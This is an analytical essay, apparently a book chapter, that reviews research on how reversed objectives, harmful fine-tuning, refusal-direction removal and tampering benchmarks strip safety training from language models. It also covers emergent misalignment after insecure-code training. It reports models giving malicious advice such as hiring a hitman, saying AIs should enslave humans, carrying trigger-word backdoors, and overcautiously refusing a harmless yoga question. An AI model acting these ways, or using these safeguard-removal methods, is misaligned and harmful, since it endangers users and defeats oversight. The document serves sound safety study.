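In 2021 the organizers of Spiez Convergence, a Swiss conference series on chemical and biological arms control, invited the company to speak about how its technology could be misused. The company's researchers had spent decades trying to avoid toxic molecules and had never seriously considered misuse. For the talk, they changed the program's penalty for toxicity into a reward. In less than six hours on the company's own server, the program generated about 40,000 candidates that met the researchers' threshold. These included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that the program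 predicted to be even more toxic.

As with GPT-2, only part of the objective changed sign. A score of roughly "activity minus toxicity" became "activity plus toxicity", so the program still looked for molecules with a strong effect on the body. Reversing both terms would have favored toxic molecules with no activity at the chosen target. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) describes generative design methods as "indifferent to the sign of the objective" and concludes that little more than a change of sign can redirect them. That slightly understates what the researchers did. They also aimed the search at a known class of chemical weapons, so the experiment did not test the sign change alone.

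The company made none of the molecules and did not check whether anyone could. Its evidence for their toxicity was a computer model's prediction. The new molecules were very different from the substances used to train that model, and its predictions are least reliable for such molecules, so I would put no weight on the claim that they are worse than the known agents. The program did find real poisons, because its output included known agents that are undoubtedly toxic and were not in the training data either.

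 Stańczak and Niazi likewise take the experiment as evidence of how easy the redirection was, and not of how toxic any particular structure is.

Someone who finds a toxic molecule is also still far from having a weapon. In *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), who work at the two institutions that organize the conference, describe the result as a wake-up call. But they note that the treaty banning chemical weapons would cover new agents too, and that known agents are easier to produce than new ones. A would-be poisoner could therefore have used a known agent and skipped the step that the program sped up. An expert quoted in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* adds that making such a substance and handling it safely takes sophisticated chemistry and engineering, and is harder still when nobody has studied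 the substance before.

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, write that people can "in principle" repurpose toxicity-screening models to look for harmful chemicals. They worry that public prediction tools reduce the expertise this takes. They also recommend that the OPCW itself explore tools that predict the toxicity of chemicals resembling known agents, so that it can prepare for new threats. An inspector and a poisoner could therefore run the same search with the same score and differ only in what they do with the results. Of the three senses of harm, this case is closest to harmful compliance, since the program works toward whatever purpose its user has and has no tendency to refuse.

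### When a reversed objective produces competent harm

Many reversed objectives would produce only a useless system. Suppose a developer trains a model on arithmetic and gives a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. If the sign is reversed, a blank page in response to 347 × 28 earns the same reward as any number other than 9,716, and nothing in the reward teaches the model which mistakes would hurt someone. On a true-or-false test, however, getting every answer wrong takes as much knowledge as getting every answer right, because guessing gets about half of them right.

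For a reversed objective to produce competent harm, the score must distinguish bad outcomes from worse ones. Suppose the reward model in the example with three continuations had never learned to recognize explicit text and gave it 0, the same as neutral text. Reversing the objective would then raise explicit text from 1 percent to only about 4.5 percent, and cheerful text would remain the most common at 55 percent. The real accident was so bad because the raters' ban had taught the reward model to recognize explicit text.

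Safety work benefits from scores that grade harm precisely, but the same scores can be used to produce harm. The drug company needed an accurate toxicity model to keep its medicines safe, and a more accurate model is better at guiding a search either away from toxic molecules or toward them. StrongREJECT grades harmful answers finely, which makes it a good measure of harmful compliance and would also make it a good reward for anyone who wanted to increase that compliance.

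Something outside the reversed part of the score must also keep the output usable. In GPT-2, the penalty did this. The drug program's generator had learned mostly from drug-like molecules, so its proposals stayed chemically plausible. The aggressive Nao robot could still walk and point because its motor routines did not depend on the score.

A working penalty makes a chat model trained on a reversed reward unlikely to produce nonsense, even though raters usually dislike nonsense as well as harm. In the example above, the random string would need a reward of about −47 to become as common as the explicit text, which has a reward of −3. The G1 humanoid's trained preferences for humanlike movement and intact hardware have a similar effect.

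Finally, the system must already be able to do the harmful thing, at least occasionally. The formula for the best model multiplies each original probability by some factor, so a behavior that starts at zero stays at zero. In practice, reinforcement learning can strengthen a behavior only after the model has produced some examples of it. GPT-2 could write explicit passages because it had been trained on enough web text, and reversing the reward made it write them constantly. Neither GPT-2 nor the drug program had anything to gain, so these cases aren't evidence about agents that harm people for their own benefit.

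### Reward models that change sign

A reward can also reverse without a coding error. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) fine-tuned a leading reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one subject area, and the model's preferences reversed in seven other areas as well. The same data had a less complete effect on the language model the reward model was built from.

The researchers traced the reversal to two changes in the activations that the final layer uses to compute the score. Fine-tuning on any narrow set of preferences, harmful or not, moved the patterns for sound and harmful answers closer together. Only fine-tuning on harmful preferences then rotated the pattern for harmful answers to the side that receives a positive score.

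A developer who trained a chat model on these scores would have much the same problem as OpenAI in 2019, but there would be no sign error in the code to find. The damage might be smaller, because the scores separate sound answers from harmful ones less clearly and so would influence training less in either direction. But 1,000 pairs is a small dataset compared with the 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, and a mistake or an attack of that size would be easy to miss.

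Someone who wants a harmful model can also choose a harmful reward from the start. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with a reward for harmful answers took models from refusal to detailed compliance within 50 training steps. That is probably too little training to have taught the models much about the subjects involved, so it is more likely that they already had the knowledge and stopped withholding it.

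## The view that safety training is a removable layer

Models can go from refusal to detailed compliance within 50 training steps, which suggests that safety training affects which requests they answer but leaves their abilities unchanged. Someone who wants harmful help from such a model only needs to stop it from refusing, without teaching it anything new.

If safety training is a removable layer, removing it should take far less work than building the model's abilities did, and the model should then do about as well on ordinary tasks as before. Nearly all the relevant experiments measure compliance with harmful requests and no other kind of harm.

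### Ten examples in 2023

The best-known early evidence comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten harmful examples. Then they gave the models 330 harmful requests that did not overlap with the training data, and GPT-4 rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The share of answers rated 5, the most harmful, rose from 1.8 to 88.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 50 percent for Llama-2. With 50 examples, Llama-2 reached 80 percent. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten examples cost less than 20 cents.

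The test requests covered 11 kinds of harm, including malware and fraud, which is far more than ten examples can teach.

Harmless data weakened the safeguards too, though less. After one training pass through either of two common collections of ordinary instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the highest harmfulness rating to 32 or 24 percent of the requests, depending on the collection, and Llama-2 did so for 16 or 12 percent. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten some of their safety training, or that training to be helpful may make them less likely to refuse. Safeguards weakened more consistently for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories, so if safety training is a separate layer, it is weaker against some kinds of request than others.

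A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can screen the data its customers upload, but people can get around this screening. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that closed models with such a service therefore share a weakness that policymakers usually associate with open weights.

### A direction for refusal

Fine-tuning shows that the gate opens easily, but not what it consists of. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for it inside 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights. They compared each model's activations on two kinds of request:

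*r = (average activations on harmful requests) − (average activations on harmless requests)*

When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction *r* from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it to the activations for harmless requests, the models refused them. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous without proper guidance. Together, the two tests are much stronger evidence than a correlation because they show that changing the activations can both suppress and cause refusal.

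Removing the direction had little effect on most of the models' test scores. Llama-3 70B went from 79.9 to 79.8 percent on MMLU, an easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and from 91.2 to 90.8 on grade-school mathematics. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. Scores on it fell consistently, from 61.8 to 59.5 for Llama-3 70B. Arditi and colleagues note that the test includes questions on conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

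Part of that loss came from imprecise removal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions that would control refusal while disturbing harmless answers as little as possible. With their directions, the drop in TruthfulQA scores was on average 40 percent smaller than with the older method. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the score fell from 70.8 to 63.3 with the older method but only to 67.9 with the new one. A more precise method should not have helped so much if refusal were closely tied to the model's other abilities.

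Some jailbreaks seem to weaken the same refusal pattern through the prompt. Arditi and colleagues studied a string of odd text that, added to a harmful request, gets one small model to comply. The string made the refusal pattern about as weak as it is for harmless requests. The parts of the network that normally produce the pattern had shifted their attention from the request to the string. This result covers one string and one model, so it does not explain jailbreaks in general.

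Arditi and colleagues call their direction a refusal direction because of what it does, but they caution that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead. Recognizing harm is part of the machinery, while declining to cause it is part of the objective. If the same pattern did both, removing it would damage the model's understanding as well as its restraint.

Later work suggests that recognizing harm and refusing are separate processes in a model. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes 2025 experiments by Zhao and colleagues, which found one internal pattern for harmfulness at the end of the user's request and another for refusal just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal pattern but left the harmfulness pattern in place. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal signs of recognizing harm even get clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, if they are measured in the right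 place. A model can therefore recognize that a request is harmful and answer it anyway, as one would expect if refusal were a layer on top of understanding.

In some models, refusal did not depend on the direction alone. Arditi and colleagues found that, with the direction removed, Llama-2 7B complied with 80 percent of the harmful requests in a standard test when it had no system prompt, but only 23 percent when it had its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines. For Qwen 7B, the prompt made little difference. Further tests suggested that the wording of the guidelines did not fully explain the difference between the two models. For Llama-2, at least, an instruction could partly replace the trained habit of refusing. This is weak protection for an open-weight model, since whoever runs the model can delete the prompt.

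### The first words of an answer

A second account of the gate is about when it operates. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96 percent of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, suspected that these openings accounted for most of the model's safety. They tested this by supplying the first words of answers from the base model, which had no safety training. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests on its own, but to 2.1 percent when its answers had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent.

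The base models had read enough text to know that an apology is rarely followed by instructions for a burglary. Safety training can exploit this. Suppose it did nothing except make Llama-2 open 97 percent of its answers with that apology, and left the other 3 percent as harmful as before. The overall rate would be

*0.97 × 2.1% + 0.03 × 68.6% ≈ 4.1%*

The real chat model's rate was 0, so its training probably did somewhat more than this. But changing a few words would be enough to make a model look safe in most tests.

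Qi, Panda and colleagues then compared the chat models with their base models at each token of a harmful answer, using the same KL divergence that was used to measure GPT-2's distance from its starting point. The two models' predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that. Common training methods make this likely. People who write example answers do not start giving harmful advice and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so the reward rarely affects what it would write after one.

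Safety training that acts mainly on the start of an answer does little once the answer is past that point. When Qi, Panda and colleagues supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to more than 50 percent. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the first tokens most, and six updates to Llama-2's weights raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 percent.

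This account fits well with the one about directions, because Arditi and colleagues measured their direction in the short stretch of text between the user's request and the model's answer, where the model determines its opening words.

Safety training doesn't have to be this shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that made harmful text less likely throughout an answer. Between the 20th and the 100th token, it suppressed such text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did, and the resulting models held up better when an attacker supplied the first words of the answer. Whether this training also survives fine-tuning is a separate question, because fine-tuning can change a model's predictions anywhere in the answer.

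### More than one direction

Wollschläger and colleagues contradicted the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. They found that several perpendicular directions can each control refusal in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Any combination of those directions without negative weights also controls refusal, and these combinations form a cone in activation space.

Two directions at right angles are not necessarily separate mechanisms, because later layers of the network can mix them. So Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for directions that stay unaffected when the others are removed, and found several.

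In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used a broader definition of refusal. It includes declining a request because it is dangerous, but also because it leaves out necessary information, asks for something the model cannot do, or assumes that the model has a body. They computed a direction for each of 11 such categories and compared the directions by cosine similarity, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to 0.

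However, strengthening any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and the trade-off was about the same for each direction. The manner of refusal varied, from citing a policy to asking for more context. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. Removing a direction had a more selective effect. Without the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests fell sharply, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

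This corrects the details of the gate view. The refusal of harmful requests has more parts than Arditi and colleagues thought, but it can still be removed while leaving other behavior intact, including other kinds of refusal. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) accepts that refusal in newer models does not lie along one direction, but still removed it from eight models, the largest with 122 billion weights. Detailed measurements of the geometry come from models released in 2023 and 2024, so less is known about how many directions refusal involves in current models.

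### A single training prompt

In February 2026, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft reduced the harmful training data to one prompt, a fairly mild request for disinformation with no example answer. In *GRP-Obliteration*, they used a type of reinforcement learning that normally makes models better behaved, but rewarded harmful compliance instead. Training on this prompt made 15 models from six families comply with many other kinds of harmful request.

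The clearest case is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On a benchmark with 44 categories of harmful request, it complied with 13 percent of the requests before it was trained on a prompt about disinformation and 93 percent afterwards. The requests it complied with after the training included some about violence and other crimes, which the prompt contained no information about.

Russinovich and colleagues scored each method by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answered by the fraction of its ordinary performance that it kept. Averaged over the models, training on the single prompt scored 79 percent, training on a large set of prompts scored 81 percent, and removing a refusal direction scored 69 percent. If the training worked by teaching harmful skills, the larger set should have had a much bigger advantage over the single prompt.

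Some losses don't show up in the averages. After training on the single prompt, GPT-OSS-20B did slightly better than before on general knowledge and mathematics, but its score for following precise instructions fell from 69 to 59 percent. Its 93 percent compliance also drops on a stricter test, with a success rate of 46 percent on StrongREJECT's prompts. The version without a refusal direction had a success rate of only 18 percent on those prompts, although it had answered nearly everything on three easier benchmarks.

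If safety training only added a gate that blocked answers, removing the gate should not change how harmful the model judges requests to be. Russinovich and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9, before and after training on the single prompt. The average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and 93 of the requests got a lower rating. This is evidence against a gate, but it is ambiguous because a rating is also an answer, and training that rewards compliance might change what a model reports without changing what it detects. The average also stayed well above the middle of the scale. The most likely explanation is that the training mainly changed the model's willingness to answer and also shifted its idea of harm to some degree.

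The training also weakened and reshaped the refusal pattern rather than simply deleting it. In a related model, Gemma 2 9B, removing the original pattern reduced refusals from 100 to 29 percent, while removing the pattern that Russinovich and colleagues found in the retrained version reduced them only to 62 percent. The two patterns overlapped but pointed in noticeably different directions.

The same method worked less well on an image generator. Rewarding sexual images raised the share of harmful results for sexual prompts from 56 to nearly 90 percent, but the effect on violent and disturbing images was smaller and less consistent. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that the image model may never have learned some of these concepts properly, or that its safety training suppressed the concepts themselves. Either explanation supports the gate view for language models, because opening the gate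 can expose only what a model has learned and kept. A large language model is trained on text about nearly everything, so one prompt can expose a great deal.

Microsoft (2026) added in its announcement that it was not calling current safety training ineffective. The training meaningfully reduces harmful output in many products. An engineer can remove it, but it still stops most people who only type into a chat window from getting such output.

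### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

These experiments used different tests and models, which makes them hard to compare. TamperBench, a benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, applied nine attacks to 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Six of the attacks fine-tuned a model on harmful examples, two fine-tuned it on harmless text, and one disturbed its internal representations without changing any weights. The researchers tried 40 configurations for nearly every pairing of model and attack. They kept the most harmful one that lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by no more than a tenth.

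Under this cap, each of the 21 models had at least one attack that raised its harmfulness score above 0.74. For the models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special defense, the worst case was between 0.86 and 0.90. Worst cases show what a persistent attacker could achieve, but the average over the harmful attacks on these undefended models was nearly as high, at 0.82 to 0.85.

The result also held in a shorter set of runs, in which Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, on harmful examples.

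| Model | Harmful fine-tuning with LoRA | Strongest type of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.83 | not compared |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.93 | not compared |

The larger models complied about as readily as the smaller ones, and the 70-billion-parameter model gave the most harmful answers. We would expect this if the harm in an answer comes from the underlying ability that safety training restricts.

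Fine-tuning on harmless text again raised the scores with little loss of ability. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average was 0.35, compared with 0.85 after harmful fine-tuning. These results are consistent with those of Qi, Zeng and colleagues from 2023. A developer who adapts a model for an innocent purpose can weaken its safeguards without noticing, especially if they then test only its abilities.

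Some models had little to remove, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, which scored 0.64 before anyone tampered with it. A base model can also learn to refuse from its training data, without safety training. The base version of Qwen3-4B refused four of ten harmful prompts, though ten is a very small sample.

### Does competence survive?

Tampering can make a model harmful without ruining its general abilities. Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score reached 0.89 even when the attack had to keep the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy at 53 percent or higher. Without that limit, the attack reduced accuracy from 59 to 18 percent.

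MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test, so it could miss damage to other skills. Hossain and colleagues checked this on 48 combinations of model and attack. When the MMLU-Pro score fell by a tenth or more, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by that much in 79 to 89 percent of cases. Changes in harmfulness and in MMLU-Pro were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of −0.39. Tampering can reduce a model's ability, but a model can become more compliant without that loss. The loss also depends on the method. Arditi and colleagues note that jailbreak prompts can noticeably reduce the quality of a model's answers, while removing the refusal direction did not.

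The two ratings within the harmfulness score give more direct evidence because they concern the harmful answers themselves. After tampering, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers averaged 4.82 out of 5 for being specific and 4.75 for being convincing. With the 1-billion-weight Llama model, tampered versions of the base model averaged 4.33 for specificity, and tampered versions of the instruction-tuned model averaged 4.71. Training the model to give ordinary users clear, detailed answers apparently also improved its answers to harmful requests. Size had a similar effect. The tampered base versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 8 billion weights refused about equally often, but the larger one had a higher harmfulness score (0.84 against 0.76) because its answers were better.

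These comparisons are the best support in TamperBench for shared machinery, because they show that an improvement in helpfulness carries over to harm. In the Qwen3 family, however, after tampering, the fully trained models gave less specific and less convincing harmful answers than the base models did, and the smaller fully trained models also refused more often. Hossain and colleagues do not know how the Qwen developers carried out their safety training, so it is hard to say why.

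None of this shows that the harmful answers were correct, since a wrong answer can also be specific and convincing. In TamperBench, higher StrongREJECT scores tended to go with higher scores on SafetyGap, which tests whether models assist with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. But SafetyGap also measures willingness to assist, not whether the assistance works.

*Fool's Gold* shows that removing a model's refusals may not make it useful for harmful tasks. Russinovich trained models to behave normally as long as they refuse harmful requests, but to give fluent, wrong answers once someone removes the refusal. In the seven models where the method met its targets, 51 to 90 percent of answers to hazardous requests contained a flaw that a judge considered fatal to the procedure. Those rates were 27 to 84 percentage points higher than for undefended models after the same attack. An attacker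 who looked only at the style of the answers would have trouble telling the flawed ones from the correct ones.

The comparison also supports the gate view. The undefended models made fatal errors much less often, so ordinary models seem to keep most of their ability to give sound answers when they lose refusal. Russinovich had to train the errors in. But the experiment also shows that developers can make a model's answers depend on whether its refusal is intact, so that removing the refusal changes more than the decision to answer.

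### What the defenses cost

If safety training is a removable layer, developers may be able to make it harder to remove. Hossain and colleagues tested five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering or related attacks. Two of them, CRL and TAR, showed partial improvements. TAR builds resistance by simulating tampering attacks during training.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro before tampering | Highest harmfulness score after tampering | Average refusal rate after harmful attacks |
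|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.45 | 0.88 | 10% |
| CRL | 0.45 | 0.87 | about 10% |
| TAR | 0.18 | 0.76 | 38% |

CRL kept all of the model's ability but gave almost no protection against harmful fine-tuning, although it reduced the damage from harmless text, from 0.35 to 0.26. TAR made refusal more durable, but the model had lost more than half of its MMLU-Pro score before anyone attacked it. Part of that loss is superficial, because 22 percent of the TAR model's responses omitted the answer letter that the test requires. A more lenient grader raised its score to 0.24, still far below 0.45.

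Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to each of three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving ability. Two of the defenses, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, but the harmful attacks still raised the average harmfulness score to 0.70 or more. These models had almost no ability left to lose before the attacks, so a cap on lost ability means little for them, and their harmfulness scores are weak evidence of how useful the answers would be.

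Defenses can work against weaker attacks. When the researchers shortened the attack, diluted its harmful data and tuned the defenses to resist it, a defense called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every defense and setting they tried. A defense like this could protect against careless or half-hearted tampering, but not against a persistent attacker.

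TAR made a model less able as well as less harmful. This could mean that helpful and harmful abilities depend on the same machinery, but ordinary damage from clumsy training would look the same. There is evidence that such damage occurred with CTRL. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same kinds of data without CTRL's special method, and its MMLU-Pro score collapsed as well. A failed defense shows only that one way of protecting a model was too blunt.

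### An open gate is not a motive

The gate view is easy to confuse with the view that only the objective differs, because both predict that a small change will turn a safe model into a harmful one. They disagree about what the change does. When Vanderelst and Winfield reversed one line of their robot's program, the robot began working against the person it had been helping. A chat model without refusal still does what the user wants, with fewer exceptions, rather than working against the user. In preliminary experiments, Arditi and colleagues found no sign that removing the refusal direction changed a model's personality or any behavior other than refusal.

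The tests consist of forbidden requests, so they could hardly have detected a hostile model. A model that refused every such request but quietly gave dangerous advice to people asking about their medication would get a harmfulness score of 0, while a tampered model that scored 0.9 might answer the same people carefully. The experiments are therefore strong evidence about what a malicious user can get from a model, but almost none about whether a model would harm someone unasked or for its own gain. Emergent misalignment, in which a model turns hostile after narrow fine-tuning, needs some further explanation, because the absence of refusal doesn't give a model any goals.

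Even for harmful compliance, the evidence for shared machinery is incomplete. Steady MMLU-Pro scores show that developers and attackers can change refusal without changing much of a model's ordinary ability, but not that harmful and ordinary answers come from the same weights. A model could store the two kinds of ability in different weights, with the same refusal mechanism controlling access to both, and tampering would leave its scores just as steady.

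## The view that training selects one character among many

Marks and colleagues argue that narrow fine-tuning can turn a model hostile because of what the model learns in pretraining. It learns to simulate many speakers, which they call personas, such as a doctor, a con artist or a film villain, since its training text contains all of them. Fine-tuning makes one persona, the Assistant, the default speaker in a chat, and a little more fine-tuning can change what kind of character the Assistant is.

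### Training examples as evidence about a character

On this account, pretraining gives a model a probability distribution over characters, and each fine-tuning example acts as evidence about which of them the Assistant is. Suppose an example pairs a request *x* with an answer *y*. Characters who would probably answer *x* with *y* gain weight, and the others lose it. In symbols, this is Bayes' rule:

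*P(c | x, y) = P(c) · P(y | x, c) / Z*

*P(c)* is the weight of character *c* before the example, *P(y | x, c)* is the probability that *c* would give this answer, and *Z* rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose users ask for ordinary code and get answers with a security hole that they didn't request and aren't told about. Say a helpful expert would write such an answer 1 percent of the time, a careless programmer 30 percent and a saboteur 90 percent. Now suppose the users ask instead for insecure code to show to a class. The expert would supply it 95 percent of the time, and the other two 90 percent.

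| Character | Starting weight | After five unrequested holes | After five requested holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful expert | 97% | almost 0% | 97.7% |
| Careless programmer | 2.9% | 10.7% | 2.2% |
| Saboteur | 0.1% | 89.3% | 0.1% |

The saboteur starts at one in a thousand, but after five answers with security holes that users didn't request, it is far more likely than a careless programmer, who would probably have got some of the answers right. If the users ask for the holes, the same five answers barely change how likely each character is.

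When training shifts a model toward the character of a saboteur, it also brings out everything else the model has learned about saboteurs, including how they might talk about their neighbors. The same can happen with harmless traits. Marks and colleagues cite a model that was trained to use outdated names for birds and began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying, for example, that the United States has 38 states.

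On this view, a model trained to be the Assistant can still produce other characters with purposes of their own. If safety training were instead a removable gate that held back only abilities, removing it would change which requests the model answers. Switching characters can also affect its answers to questions that no model would refuse, such as what to do on a boring afternoon.

The two views can both be partly right. Marks and colleagues allow that fine-tuning might add something like a content filter, which blocks certain text whichever character is speaking. They also cite studies that found a few patterns in fine-tuned models that were absent from the pretrained versions. In one study, these made up fewer than 1 percent of the patterns. The new patterns often involved refusal. Refusal could therefore come from an added filter, while honesty and goodwill are traits of the character.

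The persona view, like Vanderelst and Winfield's, holds that help and harm use the same machinery, in this case knowledge of how all sorts of people talk and act. But Vanderelst and Winfield could reverse one sign in their robot's objective without changing the rest. A character's traits are linked, so a developer who changes one may change others by accident.

Marks and colleagues don't claim that the account is complete. A model can also learn new skills during fine-tuning, such as the exact syntax for calling a piece of software. The Assistant isn't a single fixed character either, because the conversation provides further evidence about what the Assistant is like. One well-known kind of jailbreak uses a prompt that shows the Assistant complying with many harmful requests, which makes it more likely to comply with the next.

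### The insecure-code experiment

The main evidence comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a *Nature* paper that extends their February 2025 preprint. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for help with code. Each answer was code with a security vulnerability and no comment or explanation. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everyone who uses the computer permission to change the copy. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new tasks.

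The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o rated how harmful each answer was, and the researchers left out incoherent answers. The original model never gave misaligned answers, but the fine-tuned model did 20 percent of the time. It suggested that a bored user look for expired medicines in the bathroom, and that a user fed up with her husband hire a hitman. When asked for its thoughts about AI, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans.

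Betley and colleagues selected these questions, so the 20 percent is not the rate at which an ordinary user would see such answers. They also caution that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. Still, the model at least tried to harm people through its answers without being asked to, which none of the experiments on removing refusals had shown.

The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and lower for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. Some weaker models hardly showed the effect. Perhaps stronger models are better at inferring from the examples what their writer is like, but the experiments don't test this.

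Three comparisons narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce similar behavior, so training on code alone is not enough to cause it. Fine-tuning a model to obey harmful requests did not produce it either, nor did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching.

The teaching comparison is the most informative of the three because the answers are the same in both versions. If bad code damaged the model or made it forget its safety training, it should have done so in both. Only the request differs, which changes what the answer implies about whoever gave it. Betley and colleagues conclude that the assistant's perceived intent during fine-tuning probably matters, as well as the content of its answers. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child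 to be a bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play, which teaches the child to act.

The models trained to obey harmful requests did so without becoming broadly hostile. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests but gave malicious answers to harmless ones. Harmful compliance and unrequested harm can therefore each occur without much of the other, which is hard to explain if safety training only blocks harmful behavior.

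It is also a little awkward for the persona view that a model would recommend hiring a hitman in response to a marital quarrel but decline to help with a cyberattack, because someone who did both would be an odd character. Marks and colleagues can reply that fine-tuning leaves a mixture of characters, and that the context affects which one answers.

Context clearly affects how misaligned the models' answers are. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers in the form of Python code, every insecure-code model gave more misaligned answers, including models that had shown no misalignment on the original questions. They also trained GPT-4o on a dataset of number sequences, without any code. A model instructed to be evil had continued the sequences, often with numbers such as 666, and the researchers deleted those instructions before training. GPT-4o became misaligned after this training too,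 most strongly when the test questions had the same format as the training data. In another variant, a model behaved badly only when the user's message contained a trigger word. These results fit the view that a model is a mixture of characters, but they also suggest that similarity to the training data could explain some of the harm.

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had never had safety training. It answered every question with code, so they placed the questions inside a programming task. The model often gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code. With insecure code, its rate of misaligned answers was higher than the chat version's in the same setting. The exact rates are uncertain because insecure code is hard to distinguish from malice here. One answer, for example, was a script that displayed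 "join my cult". Since the base model had no safety training to lose, losing it can't explain the misaligned answers.

### Persona features

If fine-tuning changes the Assistant's character, that change may be visible inside the model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a change in GPT-4o (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They first showed that insecure code is only one of many triggers of broad misalignment. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on the incorrect answers in any subject caused broad misalignment. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than cartoonishly wrong ones.

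To compare the models before and after, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock:

*h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …, with nearly every aᵢ equal to 0*

Each *v* is a direction, usually called a feature, and *a* is its strength on a given token. The autoencoder learned 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's pretraining text. Ideally, each one represents something a person can recognize.

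Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each feature was present on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 whose strength had risen most. They then added each feature's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o to find which ones made its answers malicious while leaving at least 90 percent of them coherent. Ten features did. The most effective one, which they call the toxic persona, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and also on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a role. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm.

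Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, though nobody had fine-tuned it on bad advice. Weakening the feature in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The increase in the feature's activation separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Since the autoencoder had learned the feature from pretraining text, fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a pattern that was already in the model.

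Safety training made little difference here too. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, its misalignment score was 7 percent, which came from a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users, rather than from general hostility. After fine-tuning on incorrect answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version.

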